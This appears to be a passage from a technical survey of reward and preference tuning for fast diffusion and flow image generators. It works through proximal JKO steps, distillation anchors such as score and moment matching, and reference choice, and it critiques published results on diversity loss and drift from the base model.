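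They applied it to flow maps, which can jump between any two times on a sampling path and so generate an image in one step. With HPSv2 as the reward on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, the one-step score rose from 0.214 to 0.319, but DreamSim diversity fell from 0.790 to 0.482. With 250 steps, the score rose from 0.218 to 0.330 and diversity fell from 0.841 to 0.460. Adjoint matching ended with a lower score, 0.243, and about the same diversity, 0.453.

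The transport penalty therefore gave a better tradeoff between reward and diversity, but the model still lost 39% to 45% of its diversity. Mammadov and colleagues acknowledge that a higher reward can reduce diversity. Their comparison tables don't include any measure of distance from the base model's samples, so it is unclear how much of the diversity loss came with other drift from the base model.

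They also show, in one dimension, that transport improves most on KL when the high-reward region is rare under the base model. This helps with finding new outputs, but it is a risk when the goal is to stay close to the base model, because a learned reward is also least reliable on outputs the base model almost never produces.

### Steps from the previous model

The JKO scheme, which Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto introduced in 1998, uses W2 to control the size of each update. Given the current distribution p_k and an objective F to minimise, the next distribution is

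p_{k+1} = argmin over p of F(p) + W2(p, p_k)²/(2h).

The number h is the step size. A small h penalises movement heavily, so the distribution changes little in one round. As h shrinks towards zero, the sequence approaches a Wasserstein gradient flow, the smooth path that lowers F fastest for the distance its samples move.

The W2 term controls the speed of this process, while F determines where it ends. Suppose the base model is N(0, 1), F is the KL divergence from a fixed target N(0.5, 1), and h is 1. Each round covers half the remaining distance, so the mean goes from 0 to 0.25, then 0.375, and never passes 0.5. The fixed target prevents further drift. If F were the negative of the reward x, each round would add h to the mean indefinitely.

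Hwang and colleagues turned the scheme into a tuning method for one-step generators. Their target is the current sample distribution reweighted by exp(β · r), where β multiplies the reward. One round goes as follows:

1. A frozen copy of the generator, G_old, and the generator in training, G, turn the same noise into images y and x.
2. The reward scores y, and the code gives it an importance weight w = exp(β · r(y))/M, where M is a running average of exp(β · r). The weighted samples from G_old stand in for samples from the target.
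3. A second network, the discriminator D, learns to tell the weighted samples y from the samples x.
4. The generator trains to reduce ‖x − y‖²/(2h) − D(x).
5. After a set number of updates, G_old becomes a copy of G and the next round starts.

Steps 3 and 4 are adversarial, as in a generative adversarial network, because each network trains against the other. They replace the missing likelihoods. With KL as the divergence in F, the best discriminator for a fixed generator is, up to a constant,

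D(x) = log(target density at x / current density at x).

The discriminator therefore learns the log-ratio from samples, and the generator moves its images to where the target density exceeds its own. The squared distance is measured between images generated from the same noise, so its average is an upper bound on squared W2. The reward enters only through the weights, so the method also works for rewards without gradients, such as file size.

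Step 5 moves the starting point for the distance penalty, as the JKO scheme requires. Unlike a JKO scheme with a fixed F, it also changes the target, because the next round reweights samples from the new G_old. Hwang and colleagues cite a theorem that the gradient flow converges exponentially to its target if the target has a single, well-behaved peak, but they acknowledge that real targets usually do not have one. The theorem also assumes a fixed target, so it does not cover the version they use in practice.

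### How small steps add up

In an idealised example of resetting the reference, the base model is N(0, 1), the reward is x, β = 0.5, and every round reaches its target exactly. Reweighting N(m, 1) by exp(0.5x) gives N(m + 0.5, 1), so each round moves the mean by 0.5, which is a squared W2 distance of 0.25.

| Rounds | Mean | Sum of squared step costs | Squared W2 from base | KL(tuned, base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
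| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 3.125 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 25 | 12.5 |

After ten rounds, the squared lengths of the steps add up to 2.5, but the squared distance from the base model is 25. In general, N equal steps in the same direction produce a squared distance N times the sum of their squared lengths. Half of the tuned model's values are now above 5, a level the base model exceeds only about three times in ten million.

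The same compounding makes repeated reward weighting collapse. Because of it, the β in a paper's table alone does not show how strongly the final model favours the reward.

The W2 term would slow the model in this example, but only slightly at a large step size. With h = 15, the value Hwang and colleagues used on ImageNet, each round moves the mean 94% of the way to that round's target, and ten rounds take it to 4.7. These figures do not carry over to images, because the right value of h depends on the scale of the outputs. On ImageNet, they ran 20 rounds of 800 updates, so many steps could accumulate.

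Developers can detect the accumulation by adding up the unsquared step lengths. W2 obeys the triangle inequality, so this sum is an upper bound on the distance from the base model. In the example, the sum is 10 × 0.5 = 5, which equals the actual distance. Developers can also check more directly by comparing the current generator with the original base model on the same noise at every reset.

### Results on CIFAR-10

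Hwang and colleagues compared their method with supervised fine-tuning on high-reward samples, reward-weighted regression and a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse samples. They used three rewards: larger compressed file size, smaller compressed file size, and a classifier's log-probability that the picture shows a dog.

| Method | Large-file reward | Small-file reward | Dog reward | Large-file FID | Small-file FID | Dog FID |
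|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.30 | −1.30 | −7.71 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| Proximal steps, β = 20 | 1.62 | −0.95 | −0.87 | 55.9 | 161.9 | 67.7 |
| DPO | 1.36 | −1.28 | −8.18 | 17.5 | 60.3 | 2.90 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.96 | −0.89 | −3.82 | 109.8 | 163.4 | 31.3 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 0.92 | −0.86 | −5.56 | 162.1 | 175.1 | 35.3 |

The proximal method reached the highest reward on two of the three tasks. On small files, supervised fine-tuning got a higher reward than the proximal method at almost the same FID.

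The base model itself scores 2.90, so these FIDs compare the samples with real images. They still imply that the tuned model moved far from the base model. The square root of the Fréchet distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the tuned model's FID to the base model must be at least (√55.9 − √2.90)² ≈ 33 for large files and at least 121 for small files.

A smaller β kept the model much closer to the base model. In a separate sweep on the large-file reward, which used fewer samples for FID, the base model had a reward of 1.29 and an FID of 3.90. The reward and FID rose to 1.33 and 5.43 at β = 1, 1.42 and 9.32 at β = 3, 1.53 and 24.99 at β = 5, and 1.62 and 56.96 at β = 20. At β = 3, the model got 39% of the largest gain in reward with 10% of the largest rise in FID. It also beat DPO on both measures, which is good evidence for the method at moderate strength.

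Hwang and colleagues also compare the sweep with published results for a 20-step diffusion model. At a reward of about 1.40, the proximal method's FID is 9.32, compared with 89.79 for q-Learning and 138.89 for DPOK. But the diffusion model started at a reward of 1.10 and an FID of 29.90, so it needed a much larger gain to reach that reward. When the gains are similar, the difference between the proximal method and q-Learning is small. The reward rose by 0.30 and FID by 60 with q-Learning, compared with 0.33 and 53 with the proximal method at β = 20.

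### ImageNet and the defence of a high FID

On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, Hwang and colleagues compared their method only with DPO. They anchored DPO to the fixed base model, but their own method had no such anchor. The base model had an FID of 3.41 and an aesthetic score of 4.67.

| Reward | Base reward | DPO reward | DPO FID | Proximal reward | Proximal FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large files | 30.98 | 37.87 | 32.89 | 46.68 | 27.57 |
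| Small files | −30.98 | −18.01 | 45.18 | −19.20 | 38.92 |
| Black and white | −6.16 | −8.78 | 35.36 | −4.80 | 58.61 |
| Match to the word "red" | 12.83 | 16.01 | 30.51 | 18.02 | 59.68 |

For large files, the proximal method had a higher reward and a lower FID than DPO. On the two colour rewards, it had a higher reward but a much higher FID. Its aesthetic scores, from 4.55 to 4.92, were better than DPO's on all four tasks. However, the paper reports no measure of diversity, and aesthetic scores can't replace one because they rate each image separately. Each result also comes from training with a single fixed seed.

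Hwang and colleagues defend the high FIDs on the colour rewards by arguing that the target is far from the data, so "improving the reward necessarily increases FID". The argument is strong for the dog reward on CIFAR-10, because a model that generated only perfect dogs would still have a high FID against a dataset with ten kinds of object.

It is much weaker for the black-and-white reward, which is the negative of the average difference between each colour channel and the mean of the three channels at that pixel. Reducing the colour saturation of every base image by 22% would multiply these differences by 0.78 and raise the average reward from −6.16 to −4.80, the tuned model's score, without changing the objects, poses or backgrounds. Some increase in FID may be unavoidable, but such a mild loss of colour would probably cause a far smaller increase than the one from 3.41 to 58.61.

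The defence is also hard to reconcile with another claim in the paper, that the model evolves through "small, conservative modifications around the pre-trained distribution". Each update may be small relative to the previous model, but an FID of 161.9 on CIFAR-10 is not a small change from the base model. The β sweep suggests that the method can make conservative changes if the developer chooses a weak reward and stops early, but that its W2 term does not ensure them.

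### Why updating the target helped

Hwang and colleagues tested the target update on CIFAR-10 with the dog reward. One version reweighted samples from the original base model throughout, and the other reweighted samples from the latest G_old. With base-model samples, the reward improved slowly, and FID rose sharply around iteration 3,000 before recovering. With G_old samples, the reward rose steadily and FID rose gradually. The G_old version had a higher reward at every comparable FID.

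At matched reward, the comparison clearly favours updating. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to a growing mismatch between the fixed samples and the current generator. A further explanation is that frequent updates keep the importance weights usable. In the Gaussian example, reweighting 100 samples from N(0, 1) to represent N(0.5, 1) is about as accurate as drawing 78 samples from the target itself. For a target of N(5, 1), it would take about 70 billion reweighted samples to match one from the target, because nearly all the weight falls on samples that almost never occur.

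But updating both provides fresh samples near the current model and moves the target farther from the base model. The experiment does not show which change improved the results. In principle, one could draw fresh samples and keep the original target by correcting the weights with an estimate of the density ratio between the base model and the current one.

In both versions, the squared-distance penalty measured distance from the previous generator, so the experiment did not test a W2 penalty to the base model. It used one reward and small images, and Hwang and colleagues list the lack of a text-to-image test as a limitation.

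### Proximal steps without a base model

In a newer robotics test, *JKO-GRPO* (Kwon, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tunes flow models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. It uses no term that refers to the base model. At a given moment, the current model proposes eight actions, and a simulator tries each one. An action's advantage is its reward relative to the group's average.

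In the basic form of the paper's JKO step, an action moves to another member of the group if the gain in advantage exceeds a penalty equal to the squared distance divided by 2τ, where τ is the step size. Suppose τ = 1 and the move would raise the advantage from −0.5 to +1, a gain of 1.5. The action moves if the squared distance is 2, because the penalty is then 1, but stays if it is 4, because the penalty is then 2. The training code replaces this choice with a weighted average of the actions and trains the model to produce that average from the same noise.

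Kwon and colleagues combined this step with Flow-GRPO and set the KL penalty to zero. On simulated pick-and-place tasks, the success rate rose from 56% to 90.3%, compared with 84.7% for Flow-GRPO alone. It was also higher in all 13 unseen scenes, by 8.5 points on average, though the gains on two other benchmarks were about one point or less. All the robot results come from single training runs.

These results support using W2 steps to find better actions, and distance has a clear physical meaning for a robot's movements. The results are weak evidence that such steps preserve a base model's abilities, because the unseen scenes test the same kind of task that the reward measures.

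One ablation shows that a small move in transport distance can still change probabilities a lot. Flow-GRPO normally clips the ratio between the new and old models' step probabilities, which removes the incentive for very large changes. Without clipping, the success rate was higher after 80 iterations (81.7% vs. 77.2%) but lower after 200 (84.5% vs. 89.6%). Kwon and colleagues kept the clipping because the transport cost does not limit these ratios.

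### Small steps with a fixed limit

A method can take small steps from its latest model and still be anchored to the base model. *Flow Density Control*, by De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025), does this by including a divergence from the fixed base model in its objective. Each round improves that objective, with a KL penalty for moving away from the previous round's model.

If the objective in the Gaussian example is 0.5 · E[x] minus the KL divergence from N(0, 1), and the step penalty has a weight of 10, each round covers 10% of the remaining distance to a mean of 0.5. The mean is 0.33 after ten rounds and never passes 0.5.

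De Santi and colleagues allow other divergences from the base model, including Wasserstein distances and the maximum mean discrepancy. For the Wasserstein-1 distance, which averages distances without squaring them, they get the gradient from a discriminator trained on samples from both models. However, each round uses an existing KL-based solver for flow or diffusion models, so the algorithm does not apply directly to one-step generators.

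A simpler option for one-step generators is to add the image-by-image anchor, λ‖x − G_base(z)‖², to the generator's loss in step 4. In the Gaussian example with resets, the mean then stops at 0.25/λ, where the pull towards the base model balances the push from each new target. With λ = 0.1 it stops at 2.5, whereas without the anchor it keeps rising by 0.5 per round. Hwang and colleagues do not report testing this term with their method.

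## Using a distillation loss as the anchor

Developers usually make fast generators by distillation, training a model to reproduce in one or a few steps what a slower diffusion model, the teacher, would generate. The distillation loss already pulls the fast model towards the frozen teacher, so developers can keep using it during preference tuning and add the reward to it. Unlike the previous-model copy in the proximal scheme, the teacher stays fixed, so the loss includes any drift that builds up from small moves away from it.

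The teacher can be a different model from the base model. If the base model is a generator distilled from a diffusion model, and that diffusion model is the teacher, the distillation loss can change the generator even when the reward is zero.

Distillation anchors come in three forms:

| Form | What the loss compares | Auxiliary network |
|---|---|---|
| Output copying | The two models' outputs for the same input | No |
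| Score matching | The slopes of the two log-densities at re-noised outputs | Yes |
| Moment matching | The average clean images that fit a re-noised output | Yes |

The auxiliary network is a second diffusion model that trains on the tuned model's outputs throughout the run. The last two forms need it because a fast generator does not provide its own score or average.

### Why copying outputs can shrink variety

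In output copying, both networks receive the same noisy input x_t, and the loss is

L_copy = E‖G_tuned(x_t) − G_teacher(x_t)‖².

For a one-step generator x_t is pure noise, and this is the image-by-image anchor. Jacq, Couairon and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation*, warn that the loss can reduce diversity if the outputs are random. Let a be the tuned model's output for some input and b the teacher's. If the two draws are independent,

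E‖a − b‖² = Var(a) + Var(b) + ‖E[a] − E[b]‖².

Suppose the tuned model matches the teacher perfectly, and both outputs have variance 1 and the same mean. The loss is still 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. A model that always outputs the mean has no variance, so its loss is only 1. Minimizing the loss therefore pushes the tuned model toward having no variety. It also blurs images, because if a noisy input could become either a sparrow or a crow, the mean is a mix of both.

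The problem arises because the draws are independent. If they are correlated, the formula gains a term −2Cov(a, b). When the same random numbers drive both models in the same way, a perfect match gives a loss of 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, while always outputting the mean still gives a loss of 1, so the image-by-image anchor does penalize lost variety.

Jacq and colleagues say that their set-up avoids the side effect because their network models only the mean output for each input. The only remaining randomness in the tuned network is dropout, which switches off a random 10% of its units. The frozen copy runs without dropout, so the loss is still lower when dropout has less effect. But most of the variety among their images comes from the starting noise and the fresh noise that the sampler adds at each step, and the loss does not penalise either. In their larger ImageNet model and their weather model,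 dropout was off during tuning, so there was no dropout variance to lose.

They suggest a scoring rule for models that do learn a spread of outputs, which lowers the loss when the model's own draws differ. One such rule is E|a − b| − ½E|a − a′|, where a′ is a second draw from the tuned model. In the example with normal distributions, it gives 0.56 for the perfect match and 0.80 for always outputting the mean, so the perfect match now has the lower loss.

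### Matching scores on re-noised images

Diff-Instruct++, the method that Luo introduced for one-step generators, compares distributions. It minimises

−E[r(x₀)] + β ∫ w(t) · KL(p_t, q_t) dt,

where x₀ is a generated image, p_t and q_t are the distributions of the generator's and the teacher's images after adding noise up to level t, and w(t) weights the noise levels. The integral is called the integral KL divergence. Adding noise spreads the images off the thin surface they occupy in pixel space, which makes the log-density smooth enough for a network to learn its gradient, the score.

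One round of training goes as follows:

1. The generator produces images, and the auxiliary network trains for some steps to denoise noisy versions of them. This teaches it the score of p_t.
2. The generator produces a new image x₀, and the code adds a random amount of noise to get x_t.
3. The teacher and the auxiliary network each give a score at x_t.
4. The generator moves x₀ up the gradient of the reward and along β · w(t) · (teacher's score − auxiliary score).

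Like the pull towards base samples, this follows the gradient of a KL penalty without computing a likelihood. The reward does need a gradient.

This pull protects variety. Suppose the teacher's outputs follow N(0, 1), while the tuned model's have shrunk to a standard deviation of 0.5 around the same mean. After the code adds standard normal noise, the variances are 2 and 1.25. The score of a normal distribution with mean 0 is −x divided by its variance, so the teacher's score is −0.5x and the tuned model's is −0.8x. The teacher's score minus the tuned model's is +0.3x, which pushes samples outwards. The push is zero when the two spreads are equal and turns inwards if the tuned model's spread exceeds the teacher's.

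The teacher in these experiments also differs somewhat from the original diffusion model because it uses classifier-free guidance, as text-to-image systems normally do. Guidance exaggerates the difference between the teacher's score with the prompt and its score without it. Luo proves that distilling from a guided teacher is equivalent to tuning with a hidden reward for images that are more likely with the prompt than without it. The guidance scale equals 1 + 1/β, so the common setting of 4.5 corresponds to β ≈ 0.29. Anchoring to a guided teacher therefore pulls the tuned model towards a distribution that already favours such images more than the original model does.

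Luo tuned two one-step generators on ImageReward:

| Teacher | Reward scale | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, guidance 1.5 | 0 | 0.29 | 5.26 | 30.64 |
| | 100 | 0.46 | 5.44 | 30.33 |
| | 1,000 | 0.82 | 5.78 | 30.30 |
| PixArt-α, guidance 4.5 | 0 | 0.74 | 5.91 | 31.04 |
| | 1 | 0.85 | 6.03 | 30.76 |
| | 10 | 1.24 | 6.19 | 30.80 |

The CLIP score barely changed, but Luo observed that at the largest reward scale, images became brighter and looked more like paintings than photographs. When the prompt doesn't ask for a painting, this change is drift, and the aesthetic score rose as it happened. The tables include no FID or measure of variety.

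### Matching average denoised predictions

Moment matching distillation, which papers also abbreviate to MMD, suits models that sample in several steps. It checks the tuned model at each step:

1. The tuned model receives a noisy input x_t and predicts a clean image x̂₀.
2. The sampler uses x_t, x̂₀ and fresh noise to produce x_s, which is slightly less noisy than x_t.
3. The teacher predicts m_teacher(x_s), the average of all the clean images that could lie behind x_s.
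4. The auxiliary network predicts m_tuned(x_s), the average of the tuned model's own predictions x̂₀ that could have led to x_s.
5. The training code moves x̂₀ along m_teacher − m_tuned.

Written as a loss, this is

L_moment = E[x̂₀ · (m_tuned(x_s) − m_teacher(x_s))],

where the dot is an inner product and the code treats the bracket as a constant. Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation, the method of Jacq and colleagues, adds a reward term to it.

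Scores and average predictions carry the same information. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, the average clean value behind a noisy x is 0.5x for the teacher and 0.2x for the tuned model, so the gap is again 0.3x. However, Diff-Instruct++ adds fresh noise to a finished image, while moment matching continues from the noisy input that produced the prediction. Jacq and colleagues note that their anchor is therefore not an integral KL divergence, although it would match the Diff-Instruct loss if they added noise in the same way.

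### A loss of zero is not a match

Developers cannot read the moment-matching loss as a distance. In the same example, the loss is −0.075 when the tuned model's standard deviation is 0.5 and 1.2 when the standard deviation is 2. It is 0 when the standard deviation is 1, which is a perfect match, but also when every output is identical. Only the gradient of the loss is meaningful, and even the gradient averages to zero for a model whose outputs all equal the mean.

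The average squared gap between m_tuned and m_teacher is a better quantity to log. It is 0 when the two match, 0.11 at a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.25 for the collapsed model.

Both quantities are reliable only if the auxiliary network is up to date. Suppose the tuned model's standard deviation has just fallen to 0.5, but the auxiliary network still describes the earlier model, whose standard deviation was 1. Its prediction is then 0.5x, the same as the teacher's, so the gap is zero and the anchor doesn't pull the tuned model back, even though the model has lost half its spread. A generator that changes quickly therefore needs more auxiliary updates per round, and a small logged gap right after a jump in the reward may only mean that the auxiliary network is out of date.

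### When added noise hides a lost mode

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a further weakness of Diff-Instruct++ in *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward*, which they call terminal reward domination. Noise blurs different kinds of image together, so the penalty for dropping one of them fades as the noise grows, while the reward keeps its full strength because it scores clean images. For example, take two equally common modes at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Dropping one gives a KL divergence of log 2 ≈ 0.69 on clean samples, but only about 0.02 once the noising process has shrunk the signal to a tenth and filled the rest with noise.

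Wu and colleagues trained small networks on this example, with a reward of about 1 for positive values and 0 for negative ones. At β = 1, the tilted distribution has 73% of its samples in the rewarded mode, but Diff-Instruct++ put nearly 100% there. Their analysis predicts complete collapse for any β below 1.35 in this set-up.

This is partly a matter of scale. The threshold is inversely proportional to the weights w(t), so quadrupling them all would lower it to 0.34, and β = 1 would no longer cause a complete collapse. But no fixed scale is right for every case, because the threshold also falls with the square of the distance between the modes. Similar kinds of image merge at lower noise levels than very different ones, so the anchor is less effective at keeping crows from replacing sparrows than at keeping cars from replacing them.

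Their remedy is to put the reward into the target. They start from the tilted distribution, add noise to it, and match the generator's noisy images to the result. The target's score at a noisy point is

teacher's score + ∇ log E[exp(r(x₀)/β) | x_t],

where the average runs over the clean images that could lie behind x_t. At high noise, this average is almost the same everywhere, so the push from the reward fades together with the penalty. The ideal version of this loss has the tilted distribution as its only optimum, and in the small example it gave the correct 73%.

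The average is intractable, so Wu and colleagues estimate it by running the frozen diffusion model from x_t several times, for a few steps each, and backpropagating the reward's gradient through those steps. Their default of four runs of four steps adds 16 differentiable denoising steps to every update. The extra computation seems necessary, since a single run of one step gave a PickScore of 22.6 and an FID of 24.1, against 23.5 and 18.8 for the default.

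They tested it on a one-step version of SDXL, with PickScore as the reward. FID here measures the distance to real photographs:

| Model | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting generator (DMD2) | 22.3 | 0.83 | 33.31 | 13.7 |
| Diff-Instruct, no reward | 22.4 | 0.92 | 33.35 | 19.3 |
| Diff-Instruct++ | 22.4 | 0.92 | 33.37 | 19.0 |
| Diff-Instruct*, a variant with another divergence | 23.1 | 1.01 | 33.09 | 18.9 |
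| Diffused reward | 23.5 | 1.04 | 33.03 | 18.8 |
| Diffused reward, longer training | 23.9 | 1.10 | 32.97 | 20.6 |

The diffused reward gives the best trade-off among the tuned models, but the table does not show the failure that motivated it. Diff-Instruct++ scored no higher on the reward than Diff-Instruct, which trains without one, so in this run the reward was too weak rather than too strong. Distillation without a reward already has an FID of 19.3, so the anchor itself, or its guidance, may account for much of the FID gap between the starting generator and the tuned ones. None of the scores measures variety among images for one prompt, which is where a partial collapse would show.

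### Samples the teacher has never seen

Using a distillation loss as the anchor assumes that the teacher's predictions are correct on the inputs where the loss evaluates it. The teacher learned from noisy versions of its training images. As tuning moves the generator towards high-reward outputs, the loss evaluates the teacher on inputs unlike any of those, and Jacq and colleagues argue that this gradually invalidates the distillation signal.

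The noise level determines how far an input lies outside the range the teacher was trained on. Suppose the training data follow N(0, 1) and the tuned model produces a value of 10. After adding noise with a standard deviation of 10, that sample lies about one standard deviation from the centre of the noisy data, so the teacher was trained on many similar inputs. With noise of standard deviation 1, it lies about seven standard deviations out. An exact score would push the sample strongly back towards the data, but a network that was never trained on such inputs could output almost anything. The teacher is therefore least reliable on unfamiliar images at low noise levels, where a KL penalty is also most sensitive to the loss of a mode.

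A second mismatch affects the tuned model's inputs. Ordinary moment matching takes x_t from noisy training data. If developers simply add a reward to this method, the training inputs look less and less like those the model receives during generation. This approach also needs a dataset, and Jacq and colleagues note that the best reward achievable on that data limits the tuning.

The method uses on-policy samples, which come from the current version of the model. The tuned model generates a complete image, the code adds noise to it, and the model then predicts the clean image from the noisy one in a single step. The reward's gradient passes only through this prediction, so memory use does not grow with the number of sampling steps. Generating the images roughly doubles the training time.

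They also split the work into two phases. On ImageNet, the first phase runs moment matching alone for 50,000 steps. The second freezes the result and tunes for 10,000 steps with the loss

L_moment − λ · r + (λ/2) · L_copy,

where L_copy refers to the frozen distilled model. In this phase, a frozen copy of the auxiliary network can take the teacher's place in L_moment. That network learned from the distilled model's own outputs, so it is on familiar ground when tuning begins. The way λ enters is worth noticing. Raising it strengthens the reward and the copying term together, and only the moment-matching pull becomes weaker by comparison.

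On-policy samples fix the mismatch in the tuned model's inputs but don't widen the range of text on which the teacher is reliable. They may even make that problem more visible, because the loss now evaluates the teacher on whatever the tuned model generates. The two-phase schedule provides a good starting point, and a strong anchor keeps the samples close to it. If the reward outweighs the anchor and the samples drift anyway, the anchor's pull becomes unreliable just when it is most needed. The comparisons by Jacq and colleagues test the remedy as a whole, without measuring the teacher's error on drifted samples.

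Developers can check for the problem by adding noise to images from the tuned and base models and comparing how well the teacher recovers them. A growing error on the tuned model's images at low noise is a warning, but a small error is weaker evidence that the problem is absent, because very plain images are easy to denoise even when they are unusual.

### Results on ImageNet

On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, the first phase produced an eight-step model with an FID of 1.26, close to the teacher's 1.19. Jacq and colleagues then tuned it on four rewards: closeness to black and white, smoothness (similar neighbouring pixels), the Inception Score, and CLIP similarity to the word "red". They trained with several values of λ, measured reward and FID on 50,000 images every 2,500 steps, and compared each method's best trade-offs between the two.

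These FIDs compare the images with real ones, but they still give some indication of drift because the distilled model starts so close to the real images. By the same triangle inequality as in the CIFAR-10 results, a tuned model with an FID of 8 to real images has an FID between 2.9 and 15.6 to the distilled model's images.

The eight-step model beat one-step Diff-Instruct++ throughout, but that comparison is weak evidence about the anchors because the one-step model began with an FID of 2.65 and had only one step. The comparisons with DRaFT and HyperNoise, the noise-tuning method of Eyring and colleagues, are fairer because all three methods started from the same distilled models. Rewarded moment matching had a better trade-off on every reward, both with eight steps at 64 × 64 pixels and with two steps at 512 × 512. Its lead was largest on the CLIP reward and the Inception Score, though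 the Inception Score result is less convincing because that score and FID both rely on an Inception network.

Sample images suggest what the FIDs reflect. With "red" as the target, one version of DRaFT kept the picture of a bullfinch but added red shadows and other artifacts that raise the CLIP reward, while another coloured everything red. Rewarded moment matching reached the same reward with subtler changes.

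An ablation tested the two parts of the anchor separately. Moment matching alone did better than output copying alone on the two pixel rewards, but copying did better on the CLIP reward. Using both came close to the better of the two on all three rewards and beat both on the Inception Score. Copying may do better on CLIP because it ties every prediction to its old value, which leaves little room for small patterns that exploit CLIP, and worse on the pixel rewards because it also heavily penalizes a harmless change to every pixel. Neither part is best for all rewards, and copying needs no auxiliary network, so it is a sensible first thing to try when the outputs are not random.

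The second phase never improved the FID. A developer who starts from a poorly distilled model should expect to keep its faults.

### The GenCast weather test

GenCast is a diffusion model that forecasts the global weather 12 hours ahead and reaches longer horizons by feeding its forecasts back in. Each 12-hour step takes 59 network evaluations. Jacq and colleagues distilled it to eight, which made it about 7.5 times faster, and used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) as the reward. For forecasts x and x′ and the real outcome y, the score is

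E|x − y| − ½E|x − x′|,

and lower is better. This is the scoring rule from the variance example. It rewards forecasts that are close to the truth and as varied as the real uncertainty.

The test covered 2018, with forecasts up to 7.5 days ahead. The last column gives the share of combinations of weather variable and forecast horizon on which the fast model beat GenCast:

| Fast model | Average improvement in CRPS | Better than GenCast |
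|---|---|---|
| Moment matching, original settings | −1.32% | 4.9% |
| Moment matching, improved settings | 0.82% | 75.0% |
| With reward, inputs from the data | 1.11% | 89.2% |
| With reward, on-policy inputs | 1.51% | 93.0% |

Changing the noise schedule and adding less randomness in the sampler produced the largest increase, from 4.9% to 75%, before any reward was used. The reward and on-policy inputs then raised the figure to 93%. The main exception was humidity at horizons under two days.

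The reward covered only the first 12 hours, but the advantage over GenCast grew at longer horizons. Exploiting the 12-hour score alone would not produce this result, which matters because the model was trained and evaluated on the same score. The reward also made the forecasts' spread more realistic than moment matching alone had. The on-policy version scored better than the version trained on data inputs but had slightly worse spread.

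The test is limited evidence about anchors. Its reward, CRPS, agrees with the model's original purpose because a perfect forecaster would get the best possible score, but preference rewards seldom do. The comparison also has no run with the reward and without the anchor, so the anchor's contribution is unknown.

### An auxiliary network without a teacher

A distillation anchor subtracts the auxiliary network's prediction from the teacher's and pushes the model in that direction. *FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren et al., 2026) makes this structure explicit by rewriting a range of tuning methods as a pull towards a reference prediction plus a push from the reward. Some of the paper's tuning methods keep the auxiliary network but replace the teacher's prediction with a high-reward sample. The network then helps to raise the reward and no longer holds the model near anything.

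Lin and colleagues tuned a four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw legible text. Every run had an output-copying penalty towards the initial distilled model, with a weight of only 0.0001. Some methods also pulled the model towards a running average of its own recent versions. The last three columns show scores that the reward did not include, at the first saved checkpoint with a text accuracy above 0.82:

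| Method | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | ImageReward | GenEval2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.498 | 12.86 | 1.233 | 0.363 |
| Pull to recent versions, no auxiliary network | 0.850 | 10.64 | 0.887 | 0.306 |
| Pull to recent versions, auxiliary network | 0.829 | 7.58 | 0.556 | 0.277 |
| Auxiliary network only | 0.936 | 5.05 | 0.092 | 0.244 |

The two methods that pull the model toward its recent versions reached similar rewards, which makes them roughly comparable. The one without an auxiliary network reached slightly higher text accuracy and lost much less on HPSv3, a learned measure of human preference. The last method reached a higher reward, so part of its larger drop may reflect more tuning. These results all come from single runs. They show that a copying penalty can fail to protect the model at the chosen strength, but not that it would fail at a larger weight.

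When the reward was instead the sum of three image-preference and prompt-matching scores, six of the seven methods made the model worse at drawing text. Accuracy fell from 0.507 to between 0.382 and 0.493 after 400 rounds. The seventh method, which follows the reward's gradient, raised accuracy to 0.546, but its HPSv3 and aesthetic scores peaked within the first 100 rounds and then declined while the reward kept rising.

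Testing a model only at the number of steps used in training can also miss damage. Lin and colleagues generated images from the tuned four-step models with up to 32 steps. Average scores changed little for most models, but in two examples they selected, the image was reduced to little more than text. In one, the HPSv3 score fell from 12.18 to 0.32 while the CLIP score, part of the training reward, rose from 0.275 to 0.324. If users can choose the number of steps, developers should test for drift at each available setting.

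## Choosing the reference, the strength of the pull and what may change

Besides choosing a distance, developers have to choose which model to measure it from and how much weight to give it in the loss. They can also let training change only some parts of the generator. Limiting total drift requires a fixed reference. If training resets the reference to the current model, as in the proximal method of Hwang and colleagues, the penalty limits only the size of each step. One frozen network can still serve as several different references, because text-to-image models usually generate with guidance, which changes their predictions.

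### Guided and unguided references

With classifier-free guidance, the network makes two predictions at each sampling step, one with the prompt and one with a blank prompt. The sampler combines them as

v_guided = γ · v_prompt + (1 − γ) · v_blank,

where γ is the guidance scale. At γ = 1, the sampler uses only the prediction with the prompt. Above 1, it exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. If the two predictions are 2 and 1 in some coordinate, a guidance scale of 3 gives 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4.

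*When Anchors Shift the Target* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports how much guidance changes the scores of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Without guidance, the base model scores 0.28 on GenEval and −0.50 on ImageReward. At a guidance scale of 4.5, the same weights score 0.63 and 0.92. Many tuning methods train without guidance to save computation, so their anchors pull the tuned model towards the much weaker unguided version.

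Changing the reference also changes the target. Let q_γ be the base model's distribution of images at guidance scale γ. Since KL(p, q_γ) = KL(p, q₁) − E_p[log(q_γ/q₁)], the KL-penalised objective can be rewritten as

E_p[r] − β · KL(p, q_γ) = E_p[r + β · log(q_γ/q₁)] − β · KL(p, q₁).

Anchoring to the guided model is therefore the same as anchoring to the unguided model and adding a hidden reward for images that guidance makes more likely. Luo found the same hidden reward in guided teachers.

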